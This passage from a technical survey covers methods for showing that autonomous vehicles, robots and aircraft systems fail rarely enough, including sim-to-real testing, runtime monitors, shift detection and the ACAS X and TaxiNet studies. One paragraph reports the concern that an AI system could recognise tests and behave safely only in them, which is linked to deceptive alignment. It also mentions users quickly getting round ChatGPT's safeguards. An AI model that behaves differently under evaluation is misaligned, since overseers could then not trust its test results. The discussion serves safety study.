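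$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - S_i)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ simulated-only runs, and the second uses the $n$ pairs to correct the simulator's bias. Say a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated-only runs. In 50 paired set-ups it succeeds 39 times in the simulator and 32 times in reality, a difference of 14 percentage points. The corrected success rate is 66 per cent.

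The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is biased, as long as the team draws all the set-ups independently from the conditions it cares about. The estimate is more precise when the difference varies less from pair to pair. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount is therefore easy to correct, while one that is right on average but wrong about individual trials adds little.

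In tests with two robot control programs, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials than they would have without the simulator. When the simulator was too inaccurate, it did not help. The method also requires someone to recreate each real set-up in the simulator, which is feasible for a block on a table but harder for a junction with many drivers whose intentions nobody recorded.

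Pairing does not help with very rare failures. In the falling-object example, the simulated risk is 2 in 10 million and the threshold is 5 in 10 million. The tester would have to show that the real car fails where the simulated one passes in fewer than 3 of 10 million scenarios. Even if no such disagreement occurred, this would take about 10 million pairs. Testing the real car directly would take only 6 million trials without a failure. Using the simulator requires more trials because the disagreements have to be rarer than the failures that the threshold allows.

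### Letting only real trials count

In the method of Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, simulators affect how quickly a tester reaches a conclusion but never count as evidence. The tester considers every possible failure rate $m$ and bets against each one, starting with a wealth of 1. After each real trial the wealth becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - m)\big)$$

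where $y_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, which the tester must choose before the trial. If $m$ is the true failure rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore rule out every $m$ against which the wealth does reach 20, and the rates that remain form a 95 per cent confidence interval.

An algorithm combines the predictions of many simulators to help choose the stakes, giving more weight to the simulators that have predicted the real results best so far. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, so the wealth grows slowly and the interval stays wide, but still valid. The tester can also check the interval after every trial and stop at any time without invalidating it, unlike in a test whose length must be fixed in advance.

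Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on results from physical robots, including a humanoid following movement commands and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum. On average, the intervals were 51.6 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods. They were about 32 per cent narrower with at most 30 trials and 10 per cent narrower with at most ten trials.

Much of this improvement seems to come from better betting rather than from knowledge of the particular robot. Two of the three sets of physical tests had no matching simulator, so Chen and Weng used banks of invented probability distributions. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well overall as far larger banks of invented distributions.

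When failures are rare, the rules of the bet limit how much a simulator can reduce real testing. The tester's wealth may never become negative, so a passed trial can multiply it by at most $1/(1-m)$. After $n$ passes, the wealth is at most $1/(1-m)^n$, which reaches 20 only when $(1-m)^n = 0.05$. This takes about $3/m$ trials, as in the zero-failure rule. For a threshold of 5 in 10 million, the tester therefore needs about 6 million real trials, even with a perfect simulator.

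*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses similar bets to decide whether a new controller may replace one that is already running safely. Its method, Dejavu, trains the new controller in a simulator and then evaluates it on real recordings of the old one. If the old controller brakes half the time in some situation and the new one would brake 80 per cent of the time, a recording in which the old one braked gets a weight of 1.6. Dejavu multiplies the weights for successive decisions. The new controller goes into service only if the upper bound on its expected cost is below the safety limit.

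Dejavu's guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality, and nobody has to try the new controller in the real environment before approving it. A better simulator tends to produce controllers with a larger safety margin, which need fewer recordings to pass. But the guarantee requires that the old controller sometimes do what the new one would do, that the multiplied weights stay below a known limit, and that the way the environment responds to actions not change. To keep the weights small, Tangri and Calliess train each new controller to stay close to the old one.

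Dejavu also limits the total risk over an unlimited series of updates by dividing a fixed error budget among its tests. When a test approves a controller, its share of the budget passes to the next test, so a run of approvals does not make the tests ever stricter. In the experiments, the guarantee limited the chance of ever using an unsafe controller to 10 per cent. Dejavu stayed within this limit on three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. However, all three benchmarks used a second simulator in place of the real environment, and the violations were fairly ordinary events, such as a running robot exceeding 3.21 metres per second.

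### A failure rate of one in 10 million

If the guarantees of these methods must hold with any simulator, they must hold even with a useless one, so improving the methods cannot remove the need for so many real trials. For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the zero-failure rule requires about 30 million passes, and a good simulator cannot reduce that number.

Here is what each method would need to support a claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 10 million, at 95 per cent confidence where a confidence level applies:

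| Method | What covers the gap | Reported result | Needed for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues | An assumed limit | Valid bounds in simulated tests | No real trials, but an assumed gap well below 1 in 10 million |
| As and colleagues | Disagreement between simulators, with reality assumed to be close to them | Two physical robots kept to their limits | No real trials, but an assumption that the simulators share no important omission |
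| Sangeerth and colleagues | An assumption that the detailed simulator is close to reality | Collisions fell from 44 to 0 in 1,000 simulated runs | A different method, since this one gives no failure rate |
| Badithela and colleagues | Paired trials | 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials | At least 30 million pairs |
| Chen and Weng | Real trials | Intervals 51.6 per cent narrower | At least 30 million real trials |
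| Tangri and Calliess | Recordings of an older controller | Safe on three simulated benchmarks | At least 60 million recordings on average |

The last figure follows from their lower bound on the amount of data and assumes the best case, in which the new controller never fails and the weights stay close to 1. These recordings might still be the easiest to obtain from a large fleet, because it produces them in normal service.

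Testers need much less real data if they name the dangerous situation. In the falling-object example, a million recorded scenarios would contain about ten falling objects where the simulator predicts one. Ordinary cars with human drivers could supply the recordings. The tester could then drop objects in front of the real car 100 times on a test track and see about 20 failures. The lowest risk consistent with these two results would be about 7 in 10 million. This is enough to reject the car without waiting for a real crash, even if it had passed 10 billion simulated scenarios.

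Approving a car this way is harder because the tester would have to assume that no other situation adds much to the risk, and a million recordings provide little evidence about situations that occur once in 10 million scenarios. A claim about very rare failures therefore needs either real data on the rare events or an explicit assumption about them.

### What researchers measure

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap, and 132 compared simulated results directly with real ones or with matched real cases.

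Most of the measurements concerned how well simulated sensor data matched real data (107 studies) or how the car moved (96). Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes, including 26 that reported crash rates. Sixteen had no substantive evaluation, including 15 that proposed a way to reduce the gap. The survey covers published research, so it may understate what companies know about their own simulators.

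A more realistic camera image may not change what the car does, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a crash when the car brakes at the last moment. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run the same scenarios in simulation and reality, and to publish how often the verdicts differ in each direction. The direction matters because a car that passes in the simulator but fails on the road is dangerous, while the opposite result mostly wastes engineers' time. These comparisons would help find errors in how the simulator handles individual scenarios, but they would reveal errors in how often scenarios occur only if the researchers also recorded how common each one is on real roads.

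United Nations guidelines on automated driving already recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that researchers still have to work out which comparisons are sufficient for which claims. They also suggest that a verdict may have to stay open when a plausible error in the simulator could reverse it. That would apply to the car in the falling-object example, since a 2.5-fold error in the frequency of one rare situation would bring its simulated risk up to the threshold.

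## When the environment changes or responds to the system

A comparison between simulated and real tests is valid, at best, for the period when the real tests took place. Afterwards, the environment can change for reasons unrelated to the system, people can adapt to the system, or an adversary can look for situations where it fails.

### Drift, adaptation and attack

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives an example of drift in which a hospital replaces an imaging scanner. An AI system that reads the scans then receives slightly different images, although the patients are the same and the system did not cause the replacement. On the road, new cars may have stronger brakes than old ones, so the share of leading cars that can brake harder than 8 m/s² may rise from year to year.

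Adaptation is harder to demonstrate, but drivers do seem to treat driverless cars differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo, with a median gap of 7.58 metres, and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles, with a median gap of 9.57 metres. The difference was similar (7.51 against 9.25 metres) among target vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 per cent of cut-ins against 14.4 per cent.

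The study compares two kinds of target over a single period, so it can't show whether drivers have grown bolder as they got used to Waymo's cars. It also reports that the median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres for the Waymo, which is larger than the median gap at entry. The study's own definitions rule that out. Still, the main result agrees with a field experiment that Alhuraish and colleagues cite. A plausible reason for it is that a driver risks little by taking a gap in front of a car that always gives way.

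Residual risk depends on how often a system receives inputs that make it fail, and an adversary changes that frequency. A chatbot might give dangerous instructions in response to only one in a billion ordinary requests, but once somebody finds wording that works, that person can send it repeatedly and publish it for others. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

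### Responses that no recording contains

Data recorded before deployment cannot contain adaptation or attacks, because both are responses to a system that is not yet in use. A test fleet helps a little, but it records how people behave around a few cars they have known for weeks, which may differ from how they will behave after years among thousands of them. Attacks are even harder to record, because if the developer fixes every weakness that testers find, the recordings will not contain any attack that still works.

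Collecting new data after deployment doesn't entirely solve this. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars keep at least 2 metres of extra room where another car might cut in. But the larger gap may attract more cut-ins. If it does, the recordings used to justify the change no longer describe the traffic around the car.

He and colleagues handle variables that respond to the system by assuming the worst behaviour that expert knowledge, laws and regulations leave open. If $C$ is the set of such behaviours, the claim to prove becomes

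$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}} \in C}\; E_{P(x;\,\phi,\,\pi_{\text{nat}},\,\pi_{\text{adv}})}[f(x)] < \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ stands for the parts of the environment that respond to the system, and $\pi_{\text{nat}}$ for those that hardly do.

The set $C$ is an explicit assumption, and choosing it raises the same problem as choosing a braking limit. If $C$ allows other drivers to do anything, one of them can ram the car, so no car will ever pass verification. If $C$ excludes cut-ins with a gap under 5 metres, it excludes about 64 of the 706 cut-ins that drivers made in front of Waymo's cars. So a method that relies mainly on sampling still needs a written assumption about the behaviour that is hardest to predict.

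Sampling is also limited when the goal is to find a maximum. A tester who tries 1,000 attacks learns how bad the worst of those is, but an untried attack may be worse. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly object that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

The Waymo cut-ins are evidence against He and colleagues' view that other drivers are nearly independent of the system. A 2-metre difference in the median gap may be small enough to correct with new recordings, but nobody knows whether the difference will stay that small.

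### Tests that a system can recognise

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every empirical evaluation depends on a fairly strong assumption, such as that test inputs resemble those in operation. If a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, although by the zero-failure rule the confidence in that conclusion is only 63 per cent. The conclusion may stop being true if people get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

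A system that could tell tests from operation would break the assumption even in an environment that never changed. Suppose a system would fail in 1 of 100 scenarios, but it recognises 999 of every 1,000 tests and behaves safely in those. It would fail in only 1 of 100,000 tests, a thousandth of its failure rate in operation. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this possibility with deceptive alignment, in which an AI system subverts its evaluation by detecting features that occur only in the test environment.

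A proof about the system itself would not have this weakness, because it covers every input its assumptions allow, whether or not the input looks like a test. This is partly why Dalrymple and colleagues expect the most capable systems to need explicit models. It is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but only where somebody can complete such a proof.

### Old assumptions and old data

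Explicit models also go out of date. If a proof assumes that cars brake at no more than 8 m/s² and cars later get stronger brakes, the assumption becomes false, but rechecking the proof will not reveal this.

Engineers with a learned environment can refit it to new recordings every month. This helps with slow drift because refitting captures changes that nobody anticipated, while an engineer with a proof has to know which number to change. He and colleagues suggest concentrating the effort on scenarios where the model and reality differ most. However, refitting can't capture a change until it appears in the recordings. If hard stops rise from 1 in 100,000 scenarios to 1 in 10,000, a fleet that records 10,000 scenarios a month will record about one hard stop a month instead of one every ten months. Engineers could need most of a year to be sure that anything had changed, and the refitted environment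 would then need new tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that the distribution will shift, partly because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. The shift then has to be detected during operation. Zou (2026) adds in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the system also has to determine what the change means for safety. This is difficult with learned world models, which often leave out the assumptions under which the system may operate.

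### Checks derived from a proof

A program can compare a written assumption with measurements while the system runs, but it is difficult to find checks that are complete and give a warning in time. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive such checks from the proved model itself. In their main example, a tank holds at most $m$ litres and now contains $x$. A controller sets the flow $f$, between −1 and 1 litres per second, and can change it again after at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. The tank cannot overflow before the next change if $f \le (m-x)/\varepsilon$, and a proof by induction extends this to any length of time.

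The obvious check, whether the tank is overflowing, comes too late. ModelPlex instead takes two successive measurements and tests whether the proved model could have produced the second from the first. If the level is $x^+$ after $t$ seconds, the conditions are

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + ft, \qquad x \ge 0,\ x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

The theorem prover KeYmaera X works out these conditions in advance, so the running system only has to insert numbers into them. As long as the conditions hold, the safety proof applies to the system's actual behavior.

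If a 10-litre tank contains 9.6 litres and $\varepsilon$ is one second, the flow may be at most 0.4 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.7, a monitor replaces the command with a safe one before the valve moves, so the controller doesn't need to be verified. If it chooses 0.3, the tank should contain 9.9 litres a second later. A reading of 9.95 would mean that the model is wrong, perhaps because a valve leaks, although in practice the check has to allow for physical effects that the model neglects. Another monitor accounts for such deviations in advance. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.2, this monitor limits the chosen flow to 0.2, which keeps the tank safe even in the worst case.

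*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended this chain of proofs to executable code and tested the controller and its monitors on ordinary robot hardware. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) added inaccurate sensors and disturbances in how the machine carries out commands. It also proved when a fallback keeps the system safe. The fallback works after a bad command because the system can discard the command before it has any effect. A false model is harder to handle because the monitor detects it from physical effects that have already happened. The theorem for this case requires the fallback to act from the start of the deviation, which may be slightly earlier than the alarm. No guarantee is possible without some limit on how far reality can deviate from the model.

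For the two cars at 30 m/s, the written assumption is that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². A monitor can check this several times a second. But if the leader brakes at 10 m/s², a follower that kept the 48.75-metre gap is too close, and the proof already assumes that it brakes as hard as it can. The monitor's alarm helps this follower only if it has some capacity that the proof left out, such as stronger brakes. The alarm is more useful to the rest of the fleet, which can change to a 60-metre gap the same day.

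### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Most proofs depend on several assumptions, and sensors often cannot directly detect whether they hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, then combine the estimates. If safety requires two assumptions and the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is their product, 0.72, which treats the assumptions as independent.

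This was tried in simulation on two vehicles, an underpowered car that has to get up a hill within 110 time steps and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. One assumption in each case is that the vehicle is in a situation from which the proof succeeded. The other is that the vehicle moves and its sensors behave as the equations predict, which was false when, for example, one of the underwater vehicle's fins got stuck.

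The table gives the probability that a monitor reports higher confidence for a randomly chosen safe case than for a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Vehicle | Monitor of the situation | Monitor of the equations | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The product was better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle, and it still ranked about one pair in five wrongly. A combination fitted to data from both monitors reached 0.92 for the underwater vehicle. False assumptions were a strong sign of danger in these examples. When at least one was false, the car succeeded in only 18 per cent of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6 per cent. With more cautious assumptions, a larger share of the alarms would occur in cases where the vehicle still succeeded.

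### Watching for a shift

Engineers can test implicit assumptions only by checking whether new observations still resemble the old data, a condition Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift".

A conformal martingale is a test of this kind. Like Chen and Weng's method for failure rates, it uses bets, but here the tester bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new observation gets a score, such as how uncertain an image classifier is about it. Let $p$ be the share of scores in a reference set that are no higher. If nothing has changed, $p$ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by

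$$1 + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $\eta$ is the stake. While nothing changes, the bets are fair, so a tester who raises the alarm at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one.

With a stake of 1, if every score after a change has $p = 0.8$, the tester's wealth grows by 30 per cent per observation and the alarm comes after 12 observations. But the tester tends to lose money before the change. If the wealth has shrunk to 0.001 by then, the alarm takes 38 observations.

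The delay also depends on the score. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained programs to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. They raised the alarm at a wealth of 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent. The median delay ranged from 29 to 720 wines. The fastest score was the distance from a wine to the most similar one in the training data, which does not use the program's predictions. Scores based on prediction errors were slower and also need the true answers, which often arrive late or never.

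Liu, Prinster and Orabona worked on reducing the detection delay that follows a long quiet period. In one artificial test, an earlier method had a median delay of 24 observations when the change came immediately, but 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. Their method divides the initial wealth into many small parts and starts betting with a new part at every observation, so a part that enters just after the change has not yet lost anything. In a test with photographs, the new method needed a median of 51 heavily corrupted images to raise the alarm after 8,000 normal ones, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Both methods kept false alarms below 5 per cent. Liu, Prinster and Orabona also proved that any test that limits false alarms over its whole lifetime must have a delay that grows somewhat with the length of the quiet period.

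These guarantees assume independent observations, but successive frames from one camera are far from independent. For a car, each observation might have to be a separate trip, and 51 trips would mean driving in a changed environment for a long time.

Rare events are a bigger obstacle. To allow for chance variation in the reference set, the new method makes every bet slightly unfavourable to the tester. With 1,000 reference observations and 95 per cent confidence in that set, the tester can expect to profit only if the average of $p$ moves more than about 0.043 from 0.5. If hard stops rise from 1 in 100,000 scenarios to 1 in 10,000, the average moves by at most 0.000045. Detecting that shift would take about 900 million reference observations. A monitor that checks the written limit of 8 m/s² would register the first stop that exceeds it.

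Alarms for distribution shift are also poor indicators of harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found that conformal martingales do not in general distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. In one of their experiments, only a small fraction of the tests detected a shift that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent.

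The difference is even greater against an adversary. If a system has been proved safe under written assumptions, an attacker who stays within them cannot make it fail. A shift detector needs dozens of observations, but an attacker may need only one input and can choose one that looks ordinary.

### After the alarm

Ruchkin and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre, or asking a person for help. For slower changes, engineers can retrain the system or collect more data.

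The response to an alarm should be less drastic if false alarms are common. Suppose each of the 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 ran its own shift test, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over its lifetime. Waymo could expect up to about 224 false alarms, and stopping a car in traffic each time could itself cause crashes. One test for the whole fleet would avoid most of these alarms, but it could miss a degraded camera on a single car.

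A backup also has assumptions. The fail-safe manoeuvre that Pek and colleagues verify at every planning step is safe only while other traffic stays within the predicted limits, so it loses its guarantee if the alarm is about those limits. A better backup would assume less. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s could increase its gap to the car ahead from 48.75 to 105 metres, which is enough even if that car stops instantly. Driving 5 m/s slower than the car ahead, it would take about 11 seconds to open this gap, provided nobody cuts in.

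## Two aircraft systems verified in both ways

Most of the methods described so far come with their own test systems, which makes them hard to compare. However, researchers have analysed two aircraft systems using both written models and models fitted to data. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision, and TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images so that a controller can steer it.

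### When an ACAS X advisory is safe

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. ACAS X gives only vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

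The advisories come from a large table. To compute it, the designers used a probabilistic model of how aircraft climb, descend and turn. They set a large penalty for near collisions and a small one for each advisory, because needless advisories disturb pilots. A program then calculated a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and normally issues the advisory with the highest score.

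No table can prevent every near collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore worked out in which situations each advisory is safe. Suppose that another aircraft is $r$ metres ahead and $h$ metres higher, and that the two are closing at $c$ metres per second. An advisory to climb is safe if, at every time $t$,

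$$|r - ct| > 152 \quad\text{or}\quad h < z(t) - 30$$

where $z(t)$ is the lowest height, relative to its starting point, that the pilot's aircraft can have if the pilot obeys. In other words, whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the other one must be more than 30 metres below.

Take two aircraft that are flying level at the same height and closing head-on at 300 m/s. If the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate of 7.62 m/s after 3.1 seconds, and from then on $z(t) = 7.62t - 11.8$. It is 30 metres higher after about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start at least 1.8 km apart. The distance depends heavily on what the proof assumes about the pilot:

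| Assumption about the pilot | Safe starting distance |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | 1.8 km |
| Flies level for 5 seconds, then responds | 3.3 km |
| May accelerate downwards at a third of gravity for 5 seconds, then responds | 9.1 km |

Jeannin and colleagues' model with a delay makes the most cautious of these assumptions. It also assumes that sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder (the other aircraft) keeps a constant speed and direction. The model allows the pilot to respond more strongly than the advisory requires, because this only takes the aircraft further above the lowest path.

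The proof also covers changes in the advisory. At each step, the modelled system either keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that meets the safety condition, and the pilot may then fly in any way that complies with it. The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no such sequence ends in a near collision.

Pilots do not always comply with advisories. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) mentions the 2002 Überlingen collision, which resulted from conflicting advice by TCAS and air traffic control. The theorem gives no guarantee if a pilot follows the controller instead of the advisory.

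### Comparing the proof with the real table

A proof that certain advisories are safe does not establish that ACAS X issues them. For the 2015 study, the researchers therefore compared the real table's advisory at each grid point with those they had proved safe there. The version they examined combined one table of 698,819 points with another of 38,053,125. They found that parts of it were provably safe, but that following it in some situations could lead to a near collision. They reported these counterexamples to the developers.

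Some of the counterexamples may be harmless. The 2015 conditions require an advisory to remain safe if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. The 2016 study therefore also accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. This change matters most for preventive advisories such as "do not climb faster than 2,000 feet per minute", which leave the pilot a lot of freedom. Even with it, some real advisories conflicted with the theorem.

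Checking the grid points also does not verify the system's behavior between them. Suppose three advisories score 10, 9 and 0 at one point and 0, 9 and 10 at the next. Halfway between, interpolation gives 5, 9 and 5, so the system would choose the second advisory, which is best at neither point.

The assumption that the intruder keeps flying straight is the most likely to be false. Another airliner normally carries a collision avoidance system too, and its pilot may receive an advisory at the same moment. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses this by modelling the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. It also explains that nobody has verified the ACAS X program directly because its main table produces at least half a trillion cases.

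Other follow-ups have reduced the labour. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). Much of the difficulty came from the condition above, which refers to every time $t$. This is convenient for a proof but not for checking millions of grid points. Jeannin and colleagues had worked out the boundary of each safe region by hand, as a series of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that it matched the original condition. The 2022 method generates such boundaries automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the latest follow-up, returns to the first ACAS X model and shows how to replace one description of the safe region with the other without proving the whole system safe again.

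### Encounters drawn from radar records

Simulation can estimate how much ACAS X reduces the number of near collisions, which the proof does not establish. This requires realistic encounters. In *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*, Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues (2010) described how to generate them. They used national radar data to fit Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of each variable depends on others. A simulator uses these networks to draw the starting conditions of an encounter, such as altitude and speed, and then the changes in each aircraft's speed, turn rate and climb rate as the encounter unfolds.

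Testers run each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system and calculate the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}$$

If a million encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system and 200 with it, the ratio is 0.1. Testers can also count encounters that were safe until the system intervened. They can include late responses by pilots, sensor errors and intruders that turn, which are difficult to include in a proof.

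Simulation is much worse at finding a rare fault in the table. A million simulated encounters would probably miss a dangerous advisory that matters in only one encounter in 10 million. The comparison with the proved regions finds such an advisory however rare it is, provided it appears at a grid point. But the comparison doesn't show how often the situation arises, so developers can't use it to decide which counterexample to fix first.

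An encounter model can also go out of date. Kochenderfer and colleagues built new ones partly because those used to certify TCAS no longer represented the current mix of aircraft and airspace procedures. The designers of ACAS X also used a probabilistic model of aircraft behaviour to compute its table. If the test encounters come from a model with similar mistakes, the table will do well in testing even where both models are wrong. The proved regions do not have this weakness, because they do not depend on how the table was computed.

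### Replacing the camera with an image generator

TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A simple controller then steers the aircraft using these estimates. Engineers can describe the controller and the aircraft's motion with a few equations, but nobody has an equation for what the camera will record.

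In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a learned model. They verified a smaller network that performs the same task from greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator and trained a second network to generate similar ones. This generator takes the aircraft's position $p$, its heading $\theta$ and two further numbers, which represent everything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

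They then connected the generator to the taxiing network, which left 4 inputs to verify instead of 128. The taxiing network's estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ determine the steering angle $\phi$ and so the aircraft's next position and heading:

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta, \qquad p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

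Here $v$ is the taxiing speed of 5 m/s, $L$ is the distance of 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verification tool to calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these moves starting from it leads off the runway.

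The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of the centre line, the aircraft reaches a small region near the middle within 16 seconds and remains there. The paper gives no running time.

These results hold only for images that the generator can produce, and the assumption that the system will receive no others is the one most likely to be false. The flight simulator's images came from one stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced visibly faulty images near the ends of the range.

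To measure how much the generator leaves out, they calculated the distance between each training image and the most similar image the generator can produce. This exposed a serious fault in an alternative generator, which apparently produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would not have covered views of the dashes. However, the measure uses the training images, so it cannot reveal a kind of image missing from them too.

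The earlier study that supplied the taxiing network gives direct evidence that such images matter. Its stress tests found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. This does not contradict the proof, because the generator was not trained to produce such noise.

The method has since become more accurate. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) treats several steps of taxiing as one larger network, so the errors from dividing the runway into cells do not build up at each step. It also lists the simplifications behind the 2021 result, including shrinking colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16.

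### Replacing perception with a table of errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed Boeing's full network, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the heading into three ranges, ran the network on 11,108 images and counted its mistakes, instead of modelling images.

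For example, 7,035 of the images showed the aircraft heading straight along the taxiway. The network's estimate was in the correct range for 4,748 of them (67.5 per cent), too far left for 30.4 per cent and too far right for 2.1 per cent. These shares became probabilities in a Markov chain, which also included similar probabilities for position and simple rules for the controller and the aircraft. The chain's size does not depend on the network's size, so the method would also work for a much larger network.

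PRISM, the program that calculates failure probabilities in such chains, took less than 0.1 seconds for a typical query. The published transition probabilities imply a 2.6 per cent chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees within three moves, and a chance of about 46 per cent within 29 moves.

These figures are more useful for comparing versions of the system than for predicting accidents. In the model, a single turn can move the aircraft sideways by a whole band, about 3 metres on average, and an estimate that is wrong by a few centimetres counts as a mistake if it falls into the next band. The figures therefore do not mean that Boeing's aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far almost half the time.

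The probabilities in the chain are uncertain because they come from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another program, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probability. This was far slower than the basic calculation and did not get beyond a horizon of 4 steps within two hours.

They also tested a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with large errors. It accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and on those images accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent for heading and from 62 to 66 per cent for position. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. With a limit of ten, the modelled chance of stopping at any one step is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. This is correct if each picture is an independent draw, but if an image fails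 because it is getting dark, the next nine will probably fail too.

Darkness turned out to be a serious problem. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. With a separate table of errors for each, they calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line in two successive periods of 20 steps:

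| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Both kinds of image in one table | 30.7% |

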